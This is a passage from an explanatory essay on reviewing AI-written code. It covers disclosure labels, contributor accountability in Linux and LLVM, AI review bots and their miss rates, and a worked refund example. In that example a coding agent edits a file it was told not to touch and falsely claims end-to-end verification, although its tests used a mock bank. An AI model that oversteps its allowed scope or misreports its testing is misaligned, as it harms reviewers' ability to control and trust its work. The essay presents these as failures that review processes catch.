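LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will now be able to tell whether AI code introduced a defect. Jonathan Corbet, a kernel developer, recalled that one purpose of naming the model was to let maintainers find the affected commits if the model turned out to be prone to a particular security flaw. But a tag on 10% of commits could never have let them do this reliably.

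Disclosure is more useful when reviewers can use it to decide what to check. In an exchange with Mauro Carvalho Chehab, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. A reviewer who learns that a model wrote both the code and the tests knows to ask for an independent example. LPAR quotes a report that kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but in the message accompanying it instead of the permanent record. LLVM still requires a label on contributions with a lot of AI-generated content, and says the label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts are generated.

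No trial shows that AI labels help reviewers find more bugs. In the experiment at Microsoft, an AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated code or how many comments they wrote. Labels are still an honest form of disclosure and easy to add.

### A person who can explain the change

LLVM adopted its policy after nuisance contributions made with AI increased during 2025. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to review it. They count as the author and must be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM strongly recommends that they write the pull request description themselves. It also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and forbids using AI on issues that maintainers set aside for beginners to learn from.

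The Linux kernel project imposes the same duty by requiring a signature. Only a person may add the `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and that person takes full responsibility for the code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes restrictions on AI tools but expects developers to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, describes what happens without that understanding in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026). He estimates that about 80% of the library's pull requests now involve AI. Some contributors respond to a review by pasting the comments into a chatbot and posting whatever comes back, so the maintainer is talking to a model through a person who adds nothing. He also reports that AI fixes have improved greatly over the past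 year, from plainly wrong to roughly right.

The argument for this requirement is by analogy, since it restores something code review has always relied on. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because an agent can write the explanation too. In a company, a colleague can ask the developer in conversation what the code does in a specific case, and the answer is difficult to fake. Open-source maintainers can rarely do that. LLVM's policy addresses this by letting maintainers act without proof of AI use. If a change doesn't seem to comply, the maintainer can ask for further justification before reviewing it, and moderators can eventually lock the discussion.

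Making someone responsible for agent changes achieves little if that person has no time to read them. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where someone has control. A developer who has to sign off 40 agent changes a day doesn't really have control over them.

### AI review first, with a record of its misses

The Linux kernel has an AI review bot called Sashiko, and Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that developers run several leading models on each patch to weed out false findings. LLVM, by contrast, doesn't allow AI tools to publish review comments that no person has checked, though reviewers may use such tools themselves.

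Bubbles.town reports that Sashiko, according to its published figures, detected 53.6% of bugs that had passed human review and later needed a fix. This rate is broadly in line with benchmark results for strong AI reviewers. It doesn't account for false alarms or bugs that nobody has found yet.

Using several models to remove false findings can also remove real ones. Suppose two models each find 60% of bugs, and their misses are independent. A team that sees only what both models report learns of 36% of the bugs (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 84% if it sees everything that either reports, including all the false alarms.

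A team can learn where people still need to look by recording the bugs its AI reviewer misses. Each time someone fixes a bug, they trace it to the change that introduced it, then note the type of bug and whether the AI reviewer had commented on it. If most of the misses over six months concern billing rules, human reviewers should concentrate on those. Fagan's inspectors used lists of recent errors in much the same way. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar retrospective as the last of five stages, but it presents a vision and does not report a trial.

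The greatest risk is that reviewers look only at the code the AI comments on, as developers did with ChatGPT's reviews. Tufano and colleagues suggested hiding the AI's comments until the human reviewer has finished, which is untested but very easy to try.

### One review of a payment change

An invented shop pays refunds by bank transfer. A developer asks an agent to let support staff refund part of a payment. Total refunds must never exceed the payment. Each request has a unique key, and repeating a request with the same key must not pay the customer twice. The agent must leave `ledger.py`, which keeps the accounts, alone. It writes this:

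```python
def refund(payment, amount, key):
    if amount > payment.amount:
        raise ValueError("refund exceeds payment")
    if saved := find_refund(key):
        return saved
    bank.transfer(payment.account, amount)
    return save_refund(key, payment, amount)
```

According to the pull request description, retries are safe and the agent has verified the feature end to end. The team gives the change a full review because it moves money.

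| Step | Result | Old or new habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the agent starts, the developer works out examples and hides one | Two refunds of £60 on a £100 payment: the second must fail | Examples are old, hiding one from the author is new for most teams |
| 2. A tool compares the edited files with the agreed scope | The agent also edited `ledger.py`, so it has to undo that | New |
| 3. The build server runs the tests and a static analyser on a clean machine | Everything passes | Old |
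| 4. The reviewer compares the test record with the description | The tests used a mock bank, so the end-to-end claim is false | New |
| 5. The build server runs the hidden example | The customer receives £120 | New for most teams |
| 6. The reviewer reads the function line by line | A crash at the wrong moment causes a double payment | Old |
| 7. The reviewer opens the AI review | A refund of −£50 passes the first check | New |
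| 8. The reviewer asks the developer what happens if the bank doesn't answer | The developer doesn't know, and has to find out before resubmitting | Asking is old, doubting that the author knows is new |
| 9. A second person approves the repaired change, and a person switches it on | The agent has credentials only for the bank's test system | Double approval is old, limits on the agent are new |

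The hidden example fails because the function compares each refund with the whole payment and ignores earlier refunds. The requirement was clear, but the agent's tests never included two refunds on one payment.

The crash in step 6 is harder to notice. Suppose the bank sends £60, but the shop's server stops before the last line saves the refund. When the support page repeats the request with the same key, the function finds no saved refund and sends another £60. The agent's own retry test passed because the mock bank answered immediately and the server never stopped between the payment and the save. In IBM's scheme this is a timing defect, and reviewers have caught such defects for decades by asking what happens if the program stops between two lines.

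The repair follows a pattern that Jarmak describes, in which the program records an action and its key before contacting the outside system. The new version rejects amounts of zero or less, then locks the payment, checks how much is left to refund and saves the request as pending. It then sends the transfer with the key attached. If the server crashes, a retry finds the pending refund and sends the same key again, and the bank ignores a key it has already processed.

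The developer reruns every example against the bank's test system, this time including a crash after the transfer. The AI reviewer had caught the negative amount, which the human reviewer overlooked, but had missed both ways of paying too much. The team adds those two to its record of misses and starts live refunds with a limit of £50 each.
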